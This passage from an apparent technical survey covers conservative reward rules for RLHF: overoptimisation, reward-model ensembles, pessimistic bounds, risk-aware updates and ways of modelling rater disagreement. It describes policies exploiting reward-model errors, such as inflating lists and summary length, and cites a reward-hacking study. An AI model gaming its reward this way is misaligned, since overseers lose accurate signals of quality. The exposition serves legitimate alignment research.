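In the litter task, caution improved the main result as well as safety. The average reward gave roughly equal weight to picking up litter and staying in the permitted area, so the robot had little reason to do more than stay there. Some candidate rewards gave no credit for staying in the area, so a policy could do well under those only by collecting litter. In the video game Boxing, BROIL scored 23.9 on average, compared with 1.7 for the best of five other methods.

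The advantage in the target task is less certain because it comes from only three training runs and the number of steps at the target varied widely. For the litter task and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report that the best value of $\lambda$ was 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. They could identify these values because they knew the true reward, but a developer who needs a conservative rule does not know it.

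## How well conservative rules work against estimation error

The case for conservative rules is strongest when all raters want the same thing and the reward model has learned it imperfectly. Training on such a model can lead to overoptimisation, where the learned score keeps rising but the true quality of the responses improves at first and then gets worse.

### How training exploits a reward model's errors

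In an invented example, 50% of a starting model's responses to a prompt are poor and worth 0, 49.9% are good and worth 1, and 0.1% are strange and worth −5. The reward model scores the poor and good responses correctly but gives the strange ones 3. Training multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Share of strange responses | Average score | Average true reward |
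|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 8.8% | 1.07 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 97.8% | 2.96 | −4.87 |

At $\beta=1$ training helps, because it mostly moves probability from poor responses to good ones. With a weaker penalty, training moves most of the probability to the strange responses. A developer who sees only the average score would think training was going better and better.

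If a response's score is too high by $\delta$, its probability grows by an extra factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$ before rescaling. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the true reward lost by training on a learned reward instead of the true one grows exponentially with the size of the error and with $1/\beta$. Their result applies to the exact solution of the training problem. In their experiments, best-of-$N$ sampling came close to the largest possible reward gain for a given KL divergence, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) fell well short.

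Overoptimisation is expensive to study with people, who would have to rate new responses at every stage of training. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores count as the truth. The gold model labels pairs of responses, a smaller reward model learns from the labels, and researchers can then track both models' scores as training proceeds. Using a larger learned reward model or more data reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it.

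### What pessimism guarantees

More comparisons do not help if they involve the wrong responses. Suppose raters compare response $a$ with $b$ thousands of times but compare $c$ with $b$ only once. The true rewards are 1 for $a$, 0 for $b$ and −1 for $c$. Response $c$ has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, its most probable reward is the highest the model allows, so a policy that picks the top-scoring response picks $c$ and loses 2 compared with $a$. The average loss is about 0.54, and further comparisons of $a$ with $b$ will not reduce it.

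Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that in one problem with four responses, a policy that maximizes the reward from a plain Bradley-Terry fit falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however large the dataset. They also proved that the fit itself becomes accurate for the kinds of pairs that raters compared. The policy fails because it can choose responses that score highly outside those comparisons, where the fit can be inaccurate.

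Their remedy is a lower confidence bound. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and draw a region around the fitted weights that contains the true weights with high probability. The region is wide in directions where the compared pairs hardly differ. They score each policy by the lowest value that any weights in the region give it, which equals the fitted value minus a multiple of a standard deviation.

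The guarantee has a short proof. Let $V(\pi)$ be a policy's true value and $L(\pi)$ its lower bound. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest lower bound and $\pi^*$ the policy with the highest true value. If the region contains the true weights, $L(\pi)\le V(\pi)$ for every policy, so

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;V(\pi^*)-L(\hat\pi)\;\le\;V(\pi^*)-L(\pi^*).$$

The second step holds because no policy has a higher lower bound than $\hat\pi$. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the bound understates the value of the best policy. Uncertainty about all the other policies drops out. When the comparisons cover every feature, this gives

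$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{m+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}\;\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar\phi^*-v)\big\|$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $m$ is the number of features and $C$ is a constant. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the compared pairs differ, and $\bar\phi^*$ is the average feature vector of the best policy's responses. The last factor is large if the data cover those responses poorly.

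The vector $v$ is a reference point, and Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. Without $v$, the unknown weight of a feature that all responses share would count as uncertainty about every response.

The same inequality holds with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$. Pessimism therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, but it may miss excellent responses that the data leave out. At a given level of coverage, no method can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

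The bound may still be uninformative for a particular system. The constant $\gamma$ is the smallest value $p(1-p)$ can take, where $p$ is the probability that a rater picks the first response of a pair. If rewards can differ by 10, dividing by $\gamma$ multiplies the bound by about 22,000. For rewards that are not weighted sums of fixed features, Zhu and colleagues proved only a weaker result, with an error term that remains even with unlimited data. They say their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks. They regard the ordinary KL penalty as a practical form of pessimism because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

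### The first tests with ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested conservative rules using labels from a gold model with 7 billion parameters. The reward models trained on these labels had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data in a different order and with different starting weights in the final layer. In some experiments, the researchers randomly flipped 25% of the labels to imitate how often human raters disagree. They then trained on the average of the five scores, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

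In best-of-$N$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles had final gold scores up to about 30% higher than single reward models. With flipped labels, the advantage grew to about 75%. The gold score never started to fall under either conservative rule, but it did under the average when labels were flipped.

In reinforcement learning with PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01), they prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With flipped labels, a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and its final performance suffered. Also with flipped labels, the variance of the ensemble members' scores, which measures their disagreement, rose by a factor of about 2.5 during training on the average score, but by only about 20% under the variance penalty. Training on the average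 had drifted toward responses that some members overrated, which the penalty is meant to prevent.

These promising results came from gold labels. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human judgments and reached a more cautious conclusion. The team trained the underlying language model from scratch five times with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each version, for a total of 25 per task and model size.

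All 25 models were about equally accurate on test comparisons between familiar responses. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time.

The source of an ensemble's diversity affected the results. For best-of-$N$ sampling on the summaries, the evaluation used a larger reward model to judge how often the selected response beat one from the starting model.

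| Scores used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Average of five from the same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Average of five from different pretraining runs | 90% |

Conservative rules added little beyond plain averaging. The plain average was usually the best rule or close to it, and taking the worst case generally did worse. Penalising the spread did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on the Reddit task. Most of the ensemble's benefit therefore came from averaging out its members' separate errors.

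### Errors that every member shares

If one of five reward models scores the strange response in the first example at 3 and the other four score it at −5, the average is −3.4 and training will discourage it. If all five score it at 3, the average, the worst case and the variance-penalised score are all 3, so no rule based only on the spread between the models can detect the error.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors of this kind, even in ensembles from different pretraining runs. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After reinforcement learning on the ensemble's average reward, about 50% of responses did. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains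 fewer claims that could be wrong.

Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but underestimate it far from the training data. For example, every member may learn from the data that slightly longer summaries are better, and extend that trend to summaries much longer than any rater saw. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards these very long summaries, which the members all wrongly score highly.

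The theory of Monteiro Paes and colleagues fits both sets of results. If the ensemble members' errors average out to zero, training on the ensemble's average approaches training on the true reward as the ensemble grows. Adding members does not remove an error that they all share.

An evaluation can also miss errors that the judge shares with the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues used both the large reward model, which had learned from the same data as the ensemble, and a general-purpose language model that had not seen the preference data. They found more overoptimisation when the language model was the judge. A developer who tests a conservative rule with a judge trained on the same comparisons will probably overestimate how well the rule works.

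### Mixing a best guess with the worst case

Training only on the worst-case score can be too conservative, so Yan, Lou and colleagues trained on a weighted mixture of that score and a nominal score (*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, 2024). Their reward model had five heads on one shared network. Each head produced a mean and a standard deviation for every response, and the nominal score came from the head with the smallest standard deviation.

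They trained Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, and measured its accuracy on 16 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities. After 800 training steps, accuracy was 2.42% higher than with ordinary training when the nominal score had 40% of the weight, and 2.03% higher when it had 60%. After 200 steps, the gains were 0.99% and 1.40%, respectively. On some benchmarks, including one of school mathematics, ordinary training made the model worse between steps 200 and 800.

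Yan and colleagues argue that overly high scores do more harm than overly low ones. Most prompts have many good answers, so a policy that misses one because of a low score can find another, but an inflated score can steadily push it in the wrong direction. On 12 of the 16 benchmarks, they got better results by training on the lowest of the five scores than by training on the highest.

Another explanation is that taking the minimum weakens training. One test replaced all the scores with random numbers from a standard normal distribution. Performance fell less with the lowest of five random scores than with a single one, and least when every response got the same score. The lowest of five such numbers varies only about two thirds as much as a single one, so the policy has less noise to fit. The average of five would vary even less. Some of the benefit on real scores may have the same cause,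 in which case a stronger KL penalty could provide it with less computation. The benchmarks also test whether the model kept its abilities, not whether people preferred its responses.

### Limiting movement where scores are uncertain

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, ask how to keep training from making a model worse than it was. They define risk as the probability that the trained policy is no better than the starting policy under the true reward. They assume that the observed scores $R$ are the true rewards $r^*$ plus bell-shaped errors with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and that training maximises the score within a limit on how far the policy moves:

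$$\max_\pi\;R^\top\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12(\pi-\pi_0)^\top H(\pi-\pi_0)\le\varepsilon.$$

The matrix $H$ determines which changes use up the limit fastest. They proved that setting $H=\Sigma$ gives the lowest possible risk for small updates. For any $H$, the change in the policy is proportional to $H^{-1}(R-c)$, where $c$ is a baseline for each prompt that makes the changes in probability sum to zero. The true gain is therefore proportional to $R^\top v$, where $v$ is $H^{-1}(r^*-c^*)$ and $c^*$ is the corresponding baseline for the true rewards. Since $v$ does not depend on the errors, $R^\top v$ follows a bell curve with mean $r^{*\top}v$ and variance $v^\top\Sigma v$, and

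$$\text{risk}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r^{*\top}v}{\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The risk is lowest when the fraction is largest, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality this happens when $H=\Sigma$. The limit $\varepsilon$ does not appear in the formula. A smaller update reduces the size of a loss but not its probability.

If the errors are independent, the best update changes each response's probability in proportion to

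$$\frac{R(y)-c}{\sigma^2(y)},$$

where $c$ is the average score for the prompt, with more weight on the more certain scores. A response that scores 2 above this baseline with a variance of 4 gains half as much probability as one that scores 1 above it with a variance of 1. Subtracting $c$ first is important, since dividing raw scores by their variances would make the result depend on the zero point.

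The covariance rule leaves a response's probability unchanged if its score equals the baseline, however uncertain the score is. The variance penalty lowers the probability of such a response just because its score is uncertain, which is a mistake if the response is good. In simulations with 50 to 1,000 equally likely responses, the covariance rule had a risk of 5% to 7%, compared with 16% to 19% for a limit that ignored uncertainty. A variance penalty with a weight of 0.1 did no better than ignoring uncertainty, and one with a weight of 1 had a risk of 20% to 33%.

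The proof covers only updates so small that no response's probability would reach zero. Individual responses from a language model have minuscule probabilities, so real training makes much larger updates. Banerjee and colleagues therefore use an approximation that keeps the usual KL limit and replaces the reward with the score divided by its variance, as above. They tested it with an ensemble of twenty reward models and a separate gold model, varying how far the policy could move.

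| Policy model and training objective | Risk at a limit of 0.5 | Limit of 2 | Limit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, average score | 15.5% | 20.2% | 37.8% |
| Pythia 1.4B, variance penalty | 15.7% | 20.3% | 37.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B, divided by variance | 14.8% | 18.7% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, average score | 27.7% | 47.2% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, variance penalty | 26.7% | 46.2% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, divided by variance | 7.0% | 5.8% | 4.7% |

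The variance penalty, which had worked very well for Coste and colleagues, gave nearly the same results here as training on the average, possibly because the researchers tried only one weight, 0.1, on language models. The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the rewards, so a larger one might have done better, although the simulations give little reason to expect it.

The same researchers' *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* looks at how much results vary between training runs. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, 80 times with ordinary PPO and 80 times with a variance-weighted limit, using an ensemble of ten reward models. With ordinary PPO, 29% of runs ended below the starting policy, compared with 5% with the limit. The limit made training more reliable, but the average true reward was about the same for both methods (0.31 and 0.34).

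In six further comparisons, a prompted language model gave an interval of scores for each response, and the interval's midpoint counted as the true reward. Risk fell in all six, by 5 to 29 percentage points. These comparisons are weaker evidence because the researchers drew the errors from the same intervals that the method used to measure uncertainty, whereas a real ensemble may show the least uncertainty where its scores are wrong.

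All of these experiments trained small models from 2024 or earlier. Stronger models may find a reward model's errors more easily, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

### What the rules need in order to work

First, the spread has to be large where the reward model is likely to be wrong. Hahami and colleagues call this calibration and point out that standard training harms it. A rater who slightly prefers a response and one who strongly prefers it produce the same label, so training discards how confident each rater was. They recommend collecting confidence ratings and training with a loss that preserves them, such as the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. They also suspect that tuning the weight on the variance partly makes up for poor calibration.

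The spread in reward models' scores can also be large for reasons unrelated to error. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models identically and compared their scores on a scale from 1 to 20. On reasoning questions, the median variance of the preferred response's score was 4.44, but the median variance of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses was only 0.01. For a typical pair, the models gave nearly the same gap and differed mainly in their zero points. Eisenstein and colleagues limited such differences in their ensembles by training the models to keep the sum of each pair's scores close to zero.

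Even a calibrated spread helps only if it differs between responses. When *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* narrowed the scoring range from 1–100 to 1–10, the uncertainties became more alike. The variance of results from ordinary training was 4.5 times that of the variance-weighted method with the wider range, but 1.8 times with the narrower one. If the developer ties the degree of pessimism to the KL coefficient, as Hahami and colleagues suggest, a conservative rule also makes less difference when the KL penalty is strong.

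The members of an ensemble must also make different errors, which is harder to achieve when they share one large network to save computation. Sharing a network rules out the separate pretraining runs that helped most in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues. Even members with different pretraining seeds still shared a preference for lists and long summaries. Collecting new human judgments of the trained policy's current responses would address such errors more directly, because the original data did not cover those responses.

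Finally, the rules require a single target. The proofs of Zhu and colleagues and Banerjee and colleagues assume one true reward, and their guarantees measure distance from it. The experiments likewise count a policy as better when one judge scores it higher or when it gives more correct answers. Coste and colleagues flipped labels to imitate disagreement between people, but random flips only add noise to the gold model's preferences. With enough labels for each pair, the majority would match the gold model every time, and the uncertainty that the rules penalise would disappear.

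## The same rules applied to conflicting values

When raters want different things, more data makes a pooled reward more certain without bringing the raters any closer together. Suppose half of them value response $a$ at 3 more than response $b$, and the other half value it at 3 less. Each response wins half the comparisons, so the pooled fit gives both the same reward. If $p$ is the share of comparisons that $a$ wins, the standard error of the fitted gap after $n$ comparisons is

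$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}=\frac{2}{\sqrt n}.$$

The standard error of the estimated gap is 0.2 after 100 comparisons and 0.02 after 10,000. Reward models trained on separate samples of either size would differ by about as much, so a penalty on the variance of their scores shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and soon makes no difference. The gap still has a standard deviation of 3 across the raters.

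The formula also gives the smallest standard error for pairs that split raters evenly. When 95% of raters choose the same response, the standard error is $4.6/\sqrt n$, more than twice as large. With equal numbers of comparisons, an ensemble trained on pooled data will therefore tend to look more certain about a pair that splits raters evenly than about one on which nearly all of them agree.

In the grant example, omission leads by 0.34 across 10,000 pooled comparisons, with a standard error of 0.02. The students' own gaps in favour of mentioning the grant are −1 and 10, with a standard deviation of 4.4. A conservative rule applied to the ensemble imposes almost no penalty, so it omits the grant, as ordinary training does.

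### From risk to inequality

To respond to conflict, a conservative rule needs a distribution over raters instead of a distribution over guesses about one shared reward. The arithmetic stays the same. If $s_g$ is the share of people in group $g$ and $r_g(y)$ is that group's reward for response $y$, the entropic rule becomes

$$W(y)=-\beta\log\sum_g s_g\,e^{-r_g(y)/\beta}.$$

Economists call this the Kolm-Pollak form and use it to measure inequality. $W(y)$ is the reward that, if everyone received it, would be as good as the unequal rewards they actually get. The amount by which it falls below the average is the loss due to inequality. A smaller $\beta$ gives more weight to whoever does worst. Mentioning the grant has a $W$ of 0.43 at $\beta=10$ and −0.78 at $\beta=1$, while omitting it has a $W$ of 0, so mentioning it is better only when $\beta$ is above about 5.2.

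Hahami and colleagues derived the formula for uncertainty about a single reward, and they say the variance is useful only if it tracks uncertainty that more data would reduce. The reasons for caution are different when the variance comes from differences between people. Under uncertainty, mentioning the grant is a gamble, and the company may choose not to take it because it could turn out badly for everyone. When values conflict, there is no gamble, so the only objection would be that the gains and losses are divided unfairly. That objection would be odd here, since the poor students are the ones who gain. The rewards measure what an answer is worth to a student, not how well off the student is.

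Even more oddly, a variance penalty can lower a response's score when some people gain more from it. At a weight of 0.1, mentioning the grant scores $1.2-0.1\times19.36=-0.74$. If the poor students stood to gain 20 instead of 10, the average would rise to 3.2 but the score would fall to −3.86. The worst case, CVaR and the entropic rule never lower a response's score because someone gains more.

### How the zero point decides the answer

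All of these scores depend on the convention that omitting the grant is worth 0 to everyone. Adding 1 to the well-off students' rewards for both answers and subtracting 10 from the poor students' would not change how any student compares the answers. Mentioning the grant would then be worth 0 to both groups, and omitting it would be worth 1 to well-off students and −10 to poor ones.

| Rule | Original zero points: mention | Original: omit | Shifted zero points: mention | Shifted: omit |
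|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Average minus 0.1 × variance | −0.74 | 0 | 0 | −3.14 |
| Worst case | −1 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Entropic rule, $\beta=1$ | −0.78 | 0 | 0 | −8.39 |

The average favours mentioning the grant by 1.2 with either set of zero points, but under every conservative rule in the table, the favoured answer changes when the zero points shift. If the company trains on the variance-penalised rewards with a KL coefficient of 0.1, starting from a model that gives both answers equally often, the assistant omits the grant about 1,600 times as often as it mentions it with the original zero points, and almost always mentions it with the shifted ones.

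Choosing the zero points means choosing a reference answer from which to measure each group's gains and losses. The reference answer is worth 0 to everyone, so it has no spread and gets no penalty. Any other answer wins only if its average gain over the reference is larger than its penalty. If the company measures from the midpoint of the two answers, both have the same variance, so the penalties cancel. Mentioning the grant then wins, with a score of 0.12 against −1.08 for the other answer.

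An obvious reference is the starting model's existing behaviour. This is reasonable when the spread comes from estimation error, because raters have usually compared many responses of that kind, and pessimism is meant to keep the policy near familiar responses. When the spread comes from conflicting values, the company may know exactly how each group compares the alternatives with the starting model. Measuring the penalty from that model then favours the people who are already content with it.

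Shirali and colleagues proved that this problem affects almost every rule for combining groups' rewards. They consider rules that calculate a response's score from the groups' rewards for that response and nothing else. If the result must be the same for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons, the score must be a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, plus a constant. The proof makes three assumptions:

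- Each group's zero point can vary independently of the others.
- The responses are varied enough for the groups' rewards to take any values within some range.
- The rule is continuous, or at least never lowers a score when a group's reward rises.

A geometric argument shows why the rule must be a weighted sum. If two lists of group rewards tie, their midpoint must tie with them too. If the midpoint were better than the first list, then adding half the difference (second minus first) to both would make the second list better than the midpoint, and so better than the first, which contradicts the tie. Repeating this step shows that every point on the straight line between the two lists ties with them, provided the rule is continuous. A rule whose ties always lie along straight, parallel lines or planes ranks responses by a weighted sum. The cube of a weighted sum would give the same ranking,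 but training depends on the gaps between scores, and changing the zero points would change the gaps between cubed scores.

The theorem excludes every conservative rule in the table, along with rules that take the minimum or the product of named groups' rewards. It does not cover the Borda score, which also depends on the raters' rewards for other responses. The theorem also does not determine the weights. Shirali and colleagues weight each person equally, arguing that anything else needs a strong justification.

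Someone who favours a conservative rule can reply that the zero points are meaningful even though they are unknown. Perhaps poor students who never hear of the grant are in a bad position, so that −10 describes their situation better than 0 does. The theorem allows for this, but it shows that the company would have to learn it from something other than comparisons, such as asking students how bad each answer would be for them.

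### Measuring losses as regret

Regret is the reward of a group's best response minus the reward of the response given, so the zero points cancel. If the assistant mentions the grant, regret is 1 for well-off students and 0 for poor students. If it omits the grant, regret is 10 for poor students. The maximum regret is therefore 1 for mentioning the grant and 10 for omitting it under either set of zero points, so the assistant should mention the grant under minimax regret. The theorem doesn't apply to regret or the Borda score because both compare each response with others.

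This repair still requires a common scale. If a point of the poor students' reward were worth only a twentieth of a point of the well-off students', omitting the grant would have a maximum regret of 0.5 and mentioning it would have a maximum regret of 1, so the rule would favor omitting it. Comparisons cannot rule out that possibility, because they do not separate the scale of a group's reward from the noise in its responses.

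The rule also ignores how many people are in each group. It would mention the grant whether 1% or 99% of students were poor. The short mention, worth −0.1 to well-off students and 9 to poor ones, has a maximum regret of 1, the same as the full mention, although its average reward is 1.72 compared with 1.2. This is because the rule treats a loss of 1 for the poor fifth as equal to a loss of 1 for everyone else. For a language model, each group's best available answer is also unclear. A developer would have to estimate it from a sample of responses, and adding one response can change which of the others the rule chooses.

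### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues applied a conservative rule to a distribution meant to capture disagreement. Their method, distributional preference learning, trains a reward model to output a range of values for each response. The range represents the values that different raters would give, or that one rater would give under different instructions. In one version, the network outputs the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a bell curve. If the values of $a$ and $b$ are independent draws from their curves, the loss for a record in which the rater chose $a$ is

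$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The other version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that $a$'s value is higher than $b$'s, with ties counting half.

Comparisons can reveal the spread because a divisive response wins about as often against strong responses as against weak ones. In a synthetic test, the options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number, while an option of 0.8 or more was worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability. Options of 0.8 or more therefore won half their comparisons with any option below 0.8. When two options below 0.8 were compared, the higher number always won. The model correctly gave wide distributions to the options of 0.8 or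 more.

The researchers summarise the effect of hidden context across a dataset with

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}.$$

This is the share of the variation in value that the model attributes to the responses themselves. A low figure suggests that something missing from the model's input affects raters' answers.

Their main experiment used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. In one part, raters chose the more helpful of two chatbot responses, and in another, the less harmful one. At first the reward models could predict from the prompt which criterion the raters had used, because the harmlessness part consisted mostly of attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To hide the objective, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. When it labelled by the original objective, it agreed with the human raters 63%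 of the time.

They then trained reward models based on LLaMA 2 7B and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. The last column shows how often each model agreed with human raters about which response to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model and training data | Harmful response scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
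|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, both: mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, both: 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values, both: mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, both: 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

One prompt asked for an article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The harmful response had a higher mean than the refusal but also a wider distribution, so its 1% quantile ($\mu-2.33\sigma$ for a bell curve) was lower. Across all pairs, scoring by the ten-value model's 1% quantile instead of its mean more than halved the preference for harmful responses without changing helpfulness accuracy. The harmful response scored higher in 25 pairs, compared with 47 under the standard model. With the bell-curve model's 1% quantile, the number fell only to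 38, and that drop may be due to chance.

The diagnostic also worked, as $r^2$ was lower when the data mixed the two objectives. In the bell-curve version, $r^2$ was 0.89 with helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 with harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 with both. In the ten-value version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because 0.53 appears with both objectives in the first version but with harmlessness alone in the second, a developer needs a comparable dataset to interpret it. Raters also never compare responses to different prompts, so the means for different prompts can drift apart without affecting the loss, which raises $r^2$.

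### How far the jailbreak result carries over

The experiment had two conflicting objectives, and the researchers knew which one should win on jailbreak prompts. The harm also lay in the low tail of the harmful response's distribution. In the grant example, the low tail for mentioning the grant reflects the nuisance to well-off students. Its 1% quantile is −1, versus 0 for omitting the grant, so this rule would leave poor students uninformed. With the shifted zero points, the rule would favor mentioning the grant.

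Distributional preference learning avoids an explicit choice of zero points only by assuming that the values of different responses are independent. If one rater's values for all responses were 5 points higher than another's, a high value for one response would make a high value for the next more likely, which independence rules out. The assumption therefore fixes the zero points without any evidence from the raters. For a single pair, the loss depends only on the sum $\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2$, so comparing a refusal with a harmful response cannot show which one is divisive. It could be the refusal, since a rater who cares only about helpfulness might well give it a low value. The wider distribution for harmful responses must have come from other comparisons and from how the network generalised.

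Independent reward draws also describe lasting disagreement poorly. Suppose half the raters love long answers and half hate them, and everyone compares a long answer with the same answer plus a typo. All of them choose the version without the typo. But if each answer's reward is drawn independently from a wide distribution, the model predicts a nearly even split. To fit the unanimous result, training has to narrow the distributions, which hides the conflict, or exaggerate the gap between their means. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) objects more generally that a separate distribution for each response cannot track the same group of raters across responses.

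Siththaranjan and colleagues used the low quantile to score existing responses, but did not train a chatbot on it. A chatbot trained that way could learn to produce responses whose spread of scores the reward model underestimates, as happened with ordinary ensembles.

### Tests on raters who really disagreed

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) tested the bell-curve method on two datasets with several human raters per pair. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs with only ties and slight preferences. Most of the disagreements the researchers sampled came from differences over matters such as length, format or how to read a vague prompt, not from raters' mistakes.

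They measured how often each reward model agreed with the raters and how well it identified disputed pairs. The second measure is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen disputed pair as more disputed than a pair the raters agreed on, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: finding disputes | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: finding disputes |
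|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Bell curve, independent draws | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Bell curve, correlated draws | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over ratings from 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

For the ordinary reward model, a small gap between two scores counted as a sign of a dispute. This test identified disputes slightly less well than guessing, even though the model was trained on every rater's label, not just the majority's. The independent-draws method found some disputes but was much less accurate at predicting which response raters preferred.

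The correlated version did better on both. During training, it assumed a stronger correlation between two responses when more raters called them a tie. It also used raters' labels of slight or significant preference, mapping each to a fixed range of the reward gap. Because Zhang and colleagues made both changes at once, the results do not show which one helped. Even the best model's 0.648 is a weak basis for penalising individual responses, because the penalty would often fall on responses that nobody disputes and miss ones that divide people.

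Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, identified another reason the bell-curve method struggles. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged, as does adding a constant to all the means. Neither change affects how a low quantile ranks responses, but rescaling affects the ranking under a variance penalty. When they trained the model on comparisons alone, its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, so the standard deviation added little separate information.

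Their remedy is to collect two further labels for each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities of exceeding them, and let $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. Then

$$\sigma=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+\sigma z_1.$$

For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response exceeds the lower one with probability 84% and the higher one with probability 50%. Then $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both about 1.

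With these labels, the reward models were more accurate in most tests, and best-of-$N$ sampling chose better responses when they were scored by a lower quantile. But a single gold reward model judged the responses, so this tests protection against error and provides little evidence about conflict between people. The threshold labels also came from another reward model or an AI judge, so they set the zero point and scale by one judge's standard rather than by what a bad answer means to each group of raters. Asking the raters themselves would be more informative, though the developer would still have to assume that they all mean the same thing by "good enough".

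### Discounting or dropping disputed items

Several methods from 2026 treat disagreement as a sign that the training signal is unreliable. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) reduces an action's effective reward when an ensemble disagrees about its value or when annotators give it varying rewards. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simulated environments. It assumes that the more annotators vary, the further the reward may be from the true one. This was reasonable in the experiments, where simulated annotators gave noisy versions of a single reward, but it can fail when students disagree about the grant, because they can all be accurately reporting what they want.

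*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) changes the size of each training step, not the reward. It estimates each rater's reliability, measures how strongly the reliable raters agree on a comparison, and makes a smaller update when they agree less. If a developer judges reliability by agreement with other raters, raters who consistently hold a minority view will look unreliable.

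Training can also skip disputed responses. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model on scores from two AI judges. When the judges' ratings of a response differed by more than 1.2 points on a five-point scale, the method replaced its reward with the average for that prompt, so the response had no effect on training. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, training on the plain average of two judges gave a score of 0.307. Skipping the roughly 5% of responses with the largest disagreements raised it to 0.347. Training on a different pair of judges, with more weight given to the more confident one, gave 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge.

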